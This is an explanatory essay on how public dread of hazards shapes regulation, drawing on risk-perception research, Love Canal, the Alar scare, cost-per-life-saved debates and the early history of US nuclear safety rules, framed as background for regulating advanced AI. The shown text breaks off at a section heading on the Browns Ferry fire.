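# Public dread and the risk of misdirected regulation of advanced AI

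## What is dread, and when is regulation misdirected?

People often fear a hazard far more, or far less, than its harm justifies, and laws often reflect that fear. In the psychology of risk, *dread* is the quality of a hazard that feels uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and fatal. *Misdirected regulation* means rules that target the wrong hazard, use a remedy that does not reduce the hazard, or are far too strict or too lax for the harm involved. Public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is growing, and legislators are drafting rules that could either lower the chance of a catastrophe or deal mainly with smaller harms that are easier to picture. The main historical comparison is nuclear power, which many Americans have dreaded since at least the 1970s.

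The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, expected few if any later cancer deaths from it. Yet they attributed stricter regulation, costlier construction and reduced operation of reactors worldwide to the accident. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same psychologists, noted that people were still reluctant to wear seat belts even though cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Slovic and a colleague sampled two American newspapers over a year and found hardly any coverage of diabetes or emphysema. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.

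That coverage matters because of salience, or how readily a danger comes to mind, whatever its size. When students and members of a civic group estimated how many people various causes kill, their guesses closely matched newspaper coverage, even after the researchers accounted for the true death tolls. Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the press had caused the errors, since editors may also print what the public already cares about. A few years later, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) still counted it among "the most perplexing problems in risk analysis" that risks experts consider minor so often cause strong public concern.

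### How psychologists measured dread

The research began as an argument over how to measure the level of risk a society accepts. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer it from the risks people already tolerated. He concluded that the public would accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary one with the same benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted the assumptions behind that method, and in 1978 they published a study in which they asked people directly what level of risk they found acceptable.

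The subjects were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. Some subjects ranked the items by the risk of dying and then gave each a number, with 10 for the least risky, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then stated whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales that described the character of the risk rather than its size.

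In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording. They recruited 75 Americans online in August 2013. The average ratings for three of the items show how sharply nuclear power stood out.

| Scale | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 2.23 |
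| Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) to science | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Mishap certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 |

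Nuclear power had the most extreme score of all 30 items for involuntariness, lack of control, newness, dread and deadliness. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, drew less than half the dread. Slovic and colleagues suspected that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons explains the difference.

The nine scales can be reduced to fewer because the answers overlap. For instance, people tend to see the hazards they consider voluntary as controllable and well known too. The researchers reduced the scales using a statistical method called factor analysis. They took the average rating of each hazard on each scale and computed the correlation between every pair of scales across the 30 hazards, 36 in all. They then looked for a few weighted sums of the scales, called factors, that would reproduce most of those correlations, and found that two were enough. Factor analysis yields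 only the weights, so the researchers named each factor based on the scales with the largest weights.

One factor, dread, consisted mainly of catastrophic potential, certainty of death and gut-level fear in the 1978 data. The other, *unknown risk*, describes hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects or poorly understood. The boundary between the two has shifted slightly. Involuntariness belonged with unknown risk in 1978. Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control to dread, and in the 2013 data both involuntariness and lack of control contributed heavily to dread. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

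### What lay people and experts meant by risk

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compares how four groups ranked the riskiness of the same 30 items. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business and professional club, and experts on risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the club members ranked it eighth. The experts considered it much less risky than any of the lay groups did, but they were more worried than the lay groups about X-rays, surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power.

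The experts in effect judged risk by yearly deaths. For the 25 items with usable estimates of those deaths, their risk scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the estimates, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Lay people's ignorance of the death tolls explains only part of this gap. When researchers asked them for yearly deaths, Slovic and colleagues reported, their answers were fairly close to the technical figures. When they judged "risk", they also considered other things, above all how bad a disastrous year could be. Almost 40 percent of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more.

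Official analysis gave a much lower number. The Reactor Safety Study, a large assessment that the US government published in 1975, concluded that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 reactors in operation. Those figures are not a reliable standard for judging the public's estimates. A committee that reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors, was "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues added that the study had set those margins with a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments. They declined to say whether the public or the experts had the more accurate view of nuclear risk overall.

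The order of perceived risks hardly changed in the 35 years between the two surveys (a rank correlation of 0.83), and in 2013 nuclear power ranked second only to handguns. What people want done about a risk has been less stable. In the early studies, Slovic and colleagues found that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it. Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce the link between how risky people think something is and how much they want that risk reduced. Their respondents rated handguns the riskiest but considered the current level of risk about acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be roughly two and a half times safer and motor vehicles five to eight times safer. A sample of 75 respondents is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people always want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread.

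Dread and unknown risk together help explain the public reaction to Three Mile Island. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to judge, for each of 30 hazards, how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. A hazard's dread and unknown-risk scores together closely predicted these judgments (a correlation of 0.92), and the judgments in turn predicted how serious the students considered the accident. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but when a reactor fails in a way its operators did not foresee, they take it as a sign that nobody quite understands reactors, and they react to that more than to the casualties.

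The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected early on that the method ignores the social processes that lead a society to pick out some dangers and overlook others. The method also relies on group averages. When Slovic and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that a person who saw more catastrophic potential in a given hazard than other people did was hardly more likely to rate it as risky. The two factors therefore describe which hazards a population dreads much better than they explain why some people are more frightened than others.

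### A test for misdirected rules

If perceptions are faulty, Slovic and colleagues warned, efforts at protection "are likely to be misdirected". To judge whether that has happened in a given case one needs a standard that does not depend on how frightening the hazard is. A simple one comes from cost-benefit analysis. A rule is worthwhile if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm over some period, L is the size of the loss if it happens, r is the fraction of the expected harm that the rule removes, and C is what the rule costs over the same period, including any new harm it causes elsewhere.

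An imaginary country has a chemical industry. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a storage tank explodes, causing a loss of $20 billion, so the expected loss (p × L) is $200 million a year. There is also a 1 in 2 chance each year of a foul-smelling but nearly harmless leak that costs $10 million to clean up, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. The legislature considers five rules.

| Rule | p × L | r | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
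|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valves on tanks | $200m | 0.60 | $120m | $30m |
| Sealed pipes against leaks | $5m | 0.90 | $4.5m | $30m |
| Warning signs around tanks | $200m | 0.01 | $2m | $30m |
| Backup valves, on top of relief valves | $200m | 0.05 more | $10m more | $90m more |
| Tank inspections instead of valves | $200m | 0.05 | $10m | $2m |

The relief valves are a good rule. The sealed pipes work very well but still fail the test because they address the wrong hazard, where even a perfect remedy could save only $5 million a year. The warning signs address the right hazard but are the wrong remedy, because a sign does not stop a tank from exploding.

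Errors in the strictness of regulation are harder to spot. Relief and backup valves together pass the test, with $130 million of benefit for $120 million, but the backup valves alone cost nine times what they save. Inspections also pass, with a net benefit of $8 million, but a legislature that required only inspections would forgo the $90 million net gain from the relief valves. To catch either mistake, one has to apply the test to each added step and to the steps that nobody took.

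For rare disasters, p is often the least reliable input to the calculation. The relief valves pay for themselves if the yearly chance of an explosion is above 1 in 400. Two engineers who put that chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 will disagree about the rule even if they agree on everything else. The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued in 1976 that nobody could defend estimates as small as those for reactor accidents, because the chance of a serious error in the analysis was much larger.

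L is also contestable. Many people think one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and would therefore give catastrophes extra weight. Slovic and colleagues considered choosing a measure of risk "a political act", in which scientists have no special authority. They also pointed out that a small but frightening accident can have immense indirect costs, so spending heavily to prevent one might be justified. On this view, some public fear that looks excessive is a legitimate part of L. The test can account for this if the user states the extra weight openly and applies it to every hazard that shares the feature.

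It is much harder to infer r from dread. Three of the scales behind the factor (catastrophic potential, deadliness and gut-level fear) concern how bad the outcome would be, which is L. The deadliness scale took the mishap as given, however likely it was. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in a German survey on AI, where people's overall verdict on a scenario followed its perceived risks and benefits and had no significant relation to how likely they thought it was. The control scale does not measure r either, because its wording was about whether a person could avoid death "by personal skill or diligence". None of the nine scales covered whether a regulator could prevent the accident. In the invented country, a public that dreads explosions has picked the right hazard, but its dread is no reason to choose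 the valves over the signs.

### Catastrophic AI risk and smaller harms

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, damage on a national or global scale, or lasting loss of human control. Discussions of this risk center on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As the technology improves, a frontier model may lose that status within a year.

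Fraud with a cloned voice or an unfair decision by hiring software can ruin the person it happens to, and is "minor" only in comparison with catastrophe. Such harms are also frequent, so p × L summed over a population may be large, and some of them have inexpensive remedies that work. A law against them can therefore pass the test easily. It is misdirected if it does little to reduce the harm it targets, if it costs far more than it saves, or if legislators adopt it as their answer to catastrophic risk without reducing that risk.

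## How does public alarm turn into rules?

Surveys of dread measure what people think in private, but a law usually requires many people to voice the same worry at once and officials to find it safer to act than to wait. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a mechanism that could produce both conditions.

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. It can feed an *availability cascade*, a self-reinforcing process in which repeated public mention of a danger makes it seem more likely, which prompts more mention. People join in for two reasons. Those who know little about a chemical, for example, take their neighbors' worry as evidence that it is dangerous. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or repeat what everyone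 else is saying, because dissent would make them unpopular. Their silence makes the discussion more one-sided for the next person who hears it.

People who know little about a risk can sensibly rely on others, so a cascade can form without anyone being foolish. But activists, companies, journalists and officials can also start one deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who try "availability entrepreneurs". Environmental groups do this when they publicize a toxic dump, and so do businesses that publicize enormous jury awards to win limits on lawsuits.

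### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several unusually wet years, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears about black sludge and burned children. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings but judged that the levels posed no threat.

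That June the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a local housewife. She went door to door with a petition, became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to tell doctors and officials about every possible symptom, even a couple of extra pimples. The local health department responded with blood test figures but did not explain them, and the figures reassured nobody. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area temporarily. The other residents asked why their health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at state expense, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency.

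From then on, contrary evidence made little difference. Within days, scientists who re-examined the data suggested that the danger had been exaggerated, but anyone who said so publicly risked being accused of a cover-up. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before peer review and it made the front page of *The New York Times*, though other scientists later discredited it. A panel Carey had set up endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites nationwide. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

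In 1982 the EPA analyzed 6,000 samples of soil, air and water and found no evidence of contamination in the evacuated area. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone at Love Canal. But they drew much of their account from a book by Aaron Wildavsky, who was skeptical of many environmental scares, and officials had to act in 1978, before the EPA study existed. The families also had good reason to be angry about a school on top of a chemical dump. The case against Superfund, the national cleanup program, is stronger. Smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise killed another 300,000. Kuran and Sunstein thought that campaigns and tax incentives to improve diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than Superfund cost.

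The EPA had been drafting the law before the news coverage of 1978, and the publicity supplied the political support to pass it.

In 1989 a cascade of public alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, took only months. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but schools had banned apples from their lunchrooms before its first announcement. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

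Kuran and Sunstein chose these cases as examples of error, so the cases cannot show how often cascades go wrong. Kuran and Sunstein also counted the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that cascades helped to spread, and accepted that such campaigns often force debate on neglected problems. *Story of Availability Campaigns* (2009), a law review article, gives that benefit more weight and argues that public pressure can produce important laws that a stagnant legislature would otherwise never have passed.

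### When the odds stop mattering

A cascade makes a danger seem more probable than it is. Sunstein later described a different failure in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments in which the probability of a frightening outcome had little effect on people's answers. One asked what people would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, people offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. The other asked how much money people would want to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. They wanted about the same amount for a 1 percent chance of the shock as for a certain one. According to *Fear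 Factor*, a report on the research in *Reason* magazine, students said they would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading an emotional account of cancer.

If someone pays W to remove a probability p of death, the implied value of preventing one death is W/p. A town whose residents would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk values preventing one death at $10 million. If they would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, the value rises to $100 million. A legislature that follows its voters' wishes will spend ten times as much per death prevented on the smaller risk. The students only said what they would pay, and taxpayers facing an actual bill might be more careful.

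Better statistics can correct a mistaken belief that a danger is common, but they do little for people who are not thinking about frequency. Sunstein noted that neglect of probability can also lead people to treat a risk as nonexistent, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* he suggested that vivid reminders of past disasters could get people to protect themselves against dangers they ignore.

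### Legislators and regulators

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, looked at what happens once such fears reach the government. He identified three faults in American risk regulation, which Zubler (1994) summarized in a review of the book.

Breyer called the first fault "tunnel vision", meaning that regulators pursue their task so zealously that they lose sight of its cost. An extra $9.3 million of cleanup at a New Hampshire waste dump raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245, though the site was a swamp where no children ate the soil or were likely to. He also thought that publicity and politics put risks on the agenda almost at random. The last fault was that agencies were inconsistent. A Federal Aviation Administration rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 for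 each life saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste implied spending $4.2 billion to prevent one death. Some rules also created new risks. One set of sewage regulations would have saved one life every five years but caused two cancer deaths every year by encouraging cities to burn the waste.

In Breyer's "vicious circle", people overestimate a risk and demand action, and Congress responds with strict laws that fit together badly. Regulators then have to set limits where the science is uncertain, so their decisions look arbitrary. The public trusts them less and demands still stricter laws. Breyer did not expect public education to break the circle. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies, who would set priorities for the whole government and have some protection from political pressure.

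Officials have reasons of their own to overreact. Zubler quotes Christopher DeMuth, who later oversaw regulation in the Reagan White House, on regulators "fearing above all a conspicuous disaster within their jurisdiction". DeMuth's example was an agency that demands a 95 percent reduction in a risk when a 90 percent reduction would cost half as much. In that case the last five percentage points cost as much as the first 90, or 18 times as much per point. An agency that stops at 90 percent will get the blame if the remaining risk causes a disaster, while few people will notice what the extra money could have done elsewhere. Politicians also have an incentive to act because they can take credit for it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, link excessive precautions to "action bias", a tendency to do something about a risk whether or not it helps.

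The response to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people aboard, followed this pattern. Nothing in the wreckage pointed to a bomb or a missile, and Kuran and Sunstein saw signs that the responsible officials did not believe there had been a terrorist attack. But a denial would have seemed callous. Within 45 days a White House commission proposed extensive security measures, and most of them became law within another month, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein feared that the measures would cause deaths by making flying more expensive and inconvenient, because some passengers would drive instead, which is more dangerous. Nobody can identify the drivers who die for that reason, so nobody blames an official. Two years after their article, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The earlier measures did not stop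 them, but the attacks made aviation terrorism a poor example of an imagined danger.

### Do priorities follow alarm?

The best-known evidence comes from the EPA. In 1986 its administrator, Lee Thomas, had about 75 of the agency's managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems, and the agency published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. The group ranked the problems by the risk that remained under existing controls, with separate rankings for cancer, other health risks, ecological damage and damage to welfare, such as harm to materials. It did not combine the four into one score. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the group, compared its rankings with national polls from 1984 to 1986.

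| Problem | Public concern | EPA experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (ranked first) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | High | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | High | High to medium |
| Pesticides on food | Medium | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Low | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low | High for health |
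| Global warming | Low (ranked last) | High for ecology and welfare, low for health |

The EPA's priorities and legal powers matched public opinion more closely than they matched the experts' ranking. The GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, cited the same study and reported that hazardous waste sites received extensive attention and money, while indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the experts considered riskier, received far less. The public's neglect of global warming is at least as important as its fear of waste dumps. Few people in the 1980s had heard much about global warming, the problem lay in the future, and there was no single culprit, so hardly anyone demanded action.

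Several facts weaken the conclusion that alarm was misdirecting the agency. A heavily regulated problem may rank low because the regulation works, a caveat in the report that RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, pointed out. Public pressure was also only one influence on the EPA's priorities. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) listed detailed legal requirements, bureaucratic habits and poor data as other obstacles to an objective ranking. The experts had also deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly distributed, all of which matter to the public. And people were not simply confused about where the danger lay. In the polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought that toxic waste near their own homes threatened their health.

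Carpenter (2025), in *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government*, quotes earlier political science research that found "an impressive congruence" between the public's priorities and those of Congress over time, though he argues that the growth of administrative agencies complicates this picture. This correlation does not show that Congress is following the public, since politicians also tell the public what to worry about.

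### What a year of life costs

If alarm distorts regulation, we would expect a country to spend much more to prevent some deaths than others. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and their co-authors tried to measure these differences in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the chance of premature death in the United States and, where they could, standardized the estimates as net cost per year of life saved.

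The median cost of the measures was $42,000 per year of life saved. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against fatal injuries and $2.8 million for the control of toxins. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. In a follow-up study of 185 measures with national data, Tengs and Graham calculated that the existing pattern of spending, which Graham called "statistical murder", saved 60,200 fewer lives a year than the same money would save if spent on the most effective measures.

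Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the sources behind these figures. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the EPA had put only 11 into effect. It had rejected or never proposed many of the others, often because they cost too much. No agency had ever proposed the most expensive item in the 1995 study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Because nobody was spending money on these unadopted measures, there was none to move to vaccinations. Heinzerling also found the same measure listed several times with different estimates. Controls on arsenic from glass plants, for example, appeared at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. And because the studies counted only years of life saved, they left out the benefits of preventing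 nonfatal illness or protecting ecosystems.

Tengs replied that companies may carry out a measure to some extent even if no agency requires it, and that the experts she consulted had said so. She had assumed that all but 20 of the 185 measures were in use to some extent. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls, and Tengs and Graham did not publish the data that would settle the question. Tengs also said that the studies were never an evaluation of federal regulation, although Graham had presented them to Congress as evidence that regulation needed reform.

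They also disagreed about discounting. Tengs and Graham reduced the value of future years of life by 5 percent annually, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about one-eighth of a year today. This lowers the measured benefit of controlling toxins, because cancer usually appears decades after exposure. Tengs defended the method with the Keeler-Cretin paradox. Suppose $1 million can save one life today. Invested at 5 percent, it becomes $2 million in about 14 years and can then save two. If future lives count in full, it is always better to wait, so nobody is ever saved. Heinzerling answered that saving lives may become more expensive, and that money spent later cannot prevent an exposure that happens today. In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, the legal scholar John Donohue had defended discounting against one of Heinzerling's earlier articles.

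Heinzerling's criticism undermines the figure of 60,200 lives and any claim that the tables describe what regulators do. It even suggests that agencies turned down many of the worst proposals. But discounting cannot explain most of the gap between toxins and injuries. At 5 percent, a 30-year delay reduces the value of a year of life by a factor of a little over four, while the medians differ by a factor of 58. The omitted benefits and unadopted proposals could explain much more of the gap, but the medians alone don't show how much.

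### The case for the public

Slovic defends lay people by arguing that they judge risk by consent, fairness and the possibility of catastrophe as well as by yearly deaths.

Two hazards might each kill ten people a year. One kills motorcyclists who enjoy riding and know it is dangerous, while the other kills people who live beside a chemical plant, never agreed to the risk and receive none of the profits. Ranking hazards by deaths treats these two as equal, which is itself a moral judgment. Someone who wants stricter rules for the plant may fully understand the numbers. It is also not irrational to fear an accident that could destroy a whole town more than the same number of deaths spread across a country, because people bereaved by scattered deaths still have their neighbors, schools and jobs.

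The public may also be right to distrust experts' risk estimates. Estimates for a new hazard depend on assumptions that nobody has tested, and the officials who offer reassurance may be the ones who approved the hazard. A critical review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* argued that many policies Breyer saw as problems reflected other values, and that the public might be right when a risk is truly uncertain.

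In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that emotion helps people see which position on a risk fits their values. Egalitarians tend to worry about industry and pollution, which they associate with inequality. Individualists tend to dismiss those dangers and worry that gun control will leave people defenseless. After a school shooting, egalitarians focus on the children killed with a gun, while individualists focus on the law that barred teachers from carrying one.

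Kahan used this theory to reinterpret the evidence that people misjudge risks. Egalitarians widely consider nuclear power dangerous while individualists mostly do not, a split we would not expect if fear simply spread from person to person. People who seem to neglect probability may be acting on a commitment that never depended on the odds. In one survey, 87 percent of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to take guns from law-abiding citizens even if that greatly reduced crime.

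Kahan and several colleagues, including Slovic, also tested the theory with nanotechnology, which about 80 percent of their subjects knew little or nothing about. Kahan predicted that emotion would matter more to people who had more information, because people need some information before they can tell what a technology means for their values. If emotion were a shortcut for people who lack information, it should matter less to those who have more. He reported that the results supported his prediction.

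Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural differences in fear come largely from limited knowledge and social influence. People believe what their friends believe, and their friends may be wrong. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that values shape experts' assessments too, and that a commitment to democracy forbids officials from dismissing popular fears as failures of reasoning. But in an earlier article, *Fear of Democracy* (2006), they and two co-authors had acknowledged that cost-benefit analysis could keep the law out of a divisive contest over whose way of life it endorses, which may be the best argument for Sunstein's reliance on experts.

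Kahan's theory can explain why people hold a belief, but not whether the belief is true. Whether a chemical causes cancer does not depend on anyone's values, and a law that perfectly expresses a community's values may still protect nobody. The theory is also little help when groups fear opposite things, as they do with guns.

### Calling a particular rule a mistake

The dispute becomes easier to settle for a single rule. Suppose people consider a harm worse than its measured size because nobody consented to it, or because it falls on a few unlucky families. One can give it a weight w, where 1 means no extra concern. The rule is then worthwhile if

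w × p × L × r > C, or w > C / (p × L × r)

In the imaginary country with the chemical industry, sealing the pipes against foul-smelling leaks cost $30 million a year and saved $4.5 million in cleanup costs. The rule is justified if people consider a leak at least 6.7 times as bad as its cleanup cost, which is not absurd for neighbors who never agreed to live with the smell. The hazardous waste rule in Breyer's book is much harder to defend this way. To justify it by the standard of the cabin fire rule, people would have to consider a death from hazardous waste 42,000 times as bad as a death in a burning aircraft, though both are involuntary and terrifying.

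A critic who cites a low death count therefore also has to count illness and other harms, and show what would happen without the rule, since a hazard may be small only because existing rules control it. They must then show that justifying the rule would mean giving the hazard more weight than people would accept for similar hazards.

Anyone who defends giving dreaded risks extra weight has to name the concern that justifies it, apply that concern consistently, and show that people still hold it once they know the odds and the price. The rule must also serve that concern. Moving families away from Love Canal relieved them of a risk they had not chosen, whatever its size. At the New Hampshire dump, nobody was going to eat the soil, so the extra cleanup could not make children safer. Its defenders would have to argue that the neighbors wanted clean land for its own sake and would still have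 wanted it at $9.3 million.

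## How did public alarm change nuclear regulation, and did reactors become safer?

The United States rewrote its nuclear safety rules several times between 1971 and 1980. Public fear drove some of the changes, while laboratory tests, a court ruling and two accidents drove others. The most useful changes corrected a mistake that engineers had made in the 1960s, when most Americans still liked nuclear power.

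In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Few people objected to nuclear power at first. In a 1956 poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had "no fear" of having a nuclear plant in their community. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored but did not control, traces the first widespread unease to the debate over fallout from bomb tests in the late 1950s. Local protests then helped stop planned reactors in New York City and at two sites in California, but a national movement against nuclear power did not form until the 1970s.

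### Bigger reactors and emergency cooling

American utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, and 68 more in the next three years. The new designs were also much larger. Some were to produce 1,100 megawatts of electricity, when nobody had yet run a plant above about 200.

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away to make steam. Control rods can stop the splitting almost at once, but the radioactive debris in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 7 percent as much as the running reactor produced. Without cooling water, this heat is enough to melt the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. Designers had relied on the containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete, to trap whatever a melted core released. In the mid-1960s the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who reviewed license applications,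 warned that the core of a large reactor might melt through the building's floor. Engineers jokingly called this "the China syndrome".

An Atomic Energy Commission task force agreed in 1967 that the containment could fail if a core melted. From then on, safety depended on preventing a meltdown, and above all on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Engineers had found the weakness in containment before most of the public had heard of it.

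The AEC did not handle the problem well. It took money from safety research to develop a new type of reactor, over the objections of its own regulatory staff. Researchers in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971, using an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the cooling water out of the core, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the same break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the findings quiet while it drew up temporary rules.

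The news leaked, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small and little-known group, joined other critics in challenging the rules. The public hearings that followed took 125 days and filled 22,380 pages of transcript. They revealed that several of the AEC's own staff and laboratory researchers also doubted the rules, mainly because the rules relied on computer programs that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules, which lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The staff expected that some plants would have to cut their output by as much as 20 percent.

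Engineering tests had exposed the weakness, but the critics prevented the AEC from settling the matter in private. An official at the reactor builder Westinghouse privately told one of the critics that the hearings were having a "good effect" on the company, which later redesigned its fuel. But both sides had spent most of their effort on one kind of accident, the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

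### A court ruling and a new agency

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly, and environmental groups sued it over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. In July 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the AEC. The ruling applied to every nuclear plant under construction or awaiting a license, and it made licensing slower and more expensive.

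The ruling did not make a meltdown less likely, nor was it meant to. Public concern for the environment had helped produce the law that the court enforced, but that concern covered much more than reactor accidents. Environmentalists were also worried about the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and bays.

By then the AEC's double role was becoming hard to defend. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in October 1971 that the agency would act as a referee and not fight the industry's political battles. The emergency cooling hearings damaged the agency's reputation further. In June 1973 President Richard Nixon proposed splitting it, mainly to bring the government's energy programs together, and the oil embargo that autumn made the matter more urgent. Many in the industry supported the split because they hoped an independent regulator would license plants faster.

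Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975. Public distrust had made the old arrangement untenable, but the energy crisis put reorganization on the president's agenda. The new agency had about 2,000 employees, nearly all of them from the AEC's regulatory staff. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists had complained to the Senate that the plan would leave the same people in charge of safety.

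### The fire at Browns Ferry

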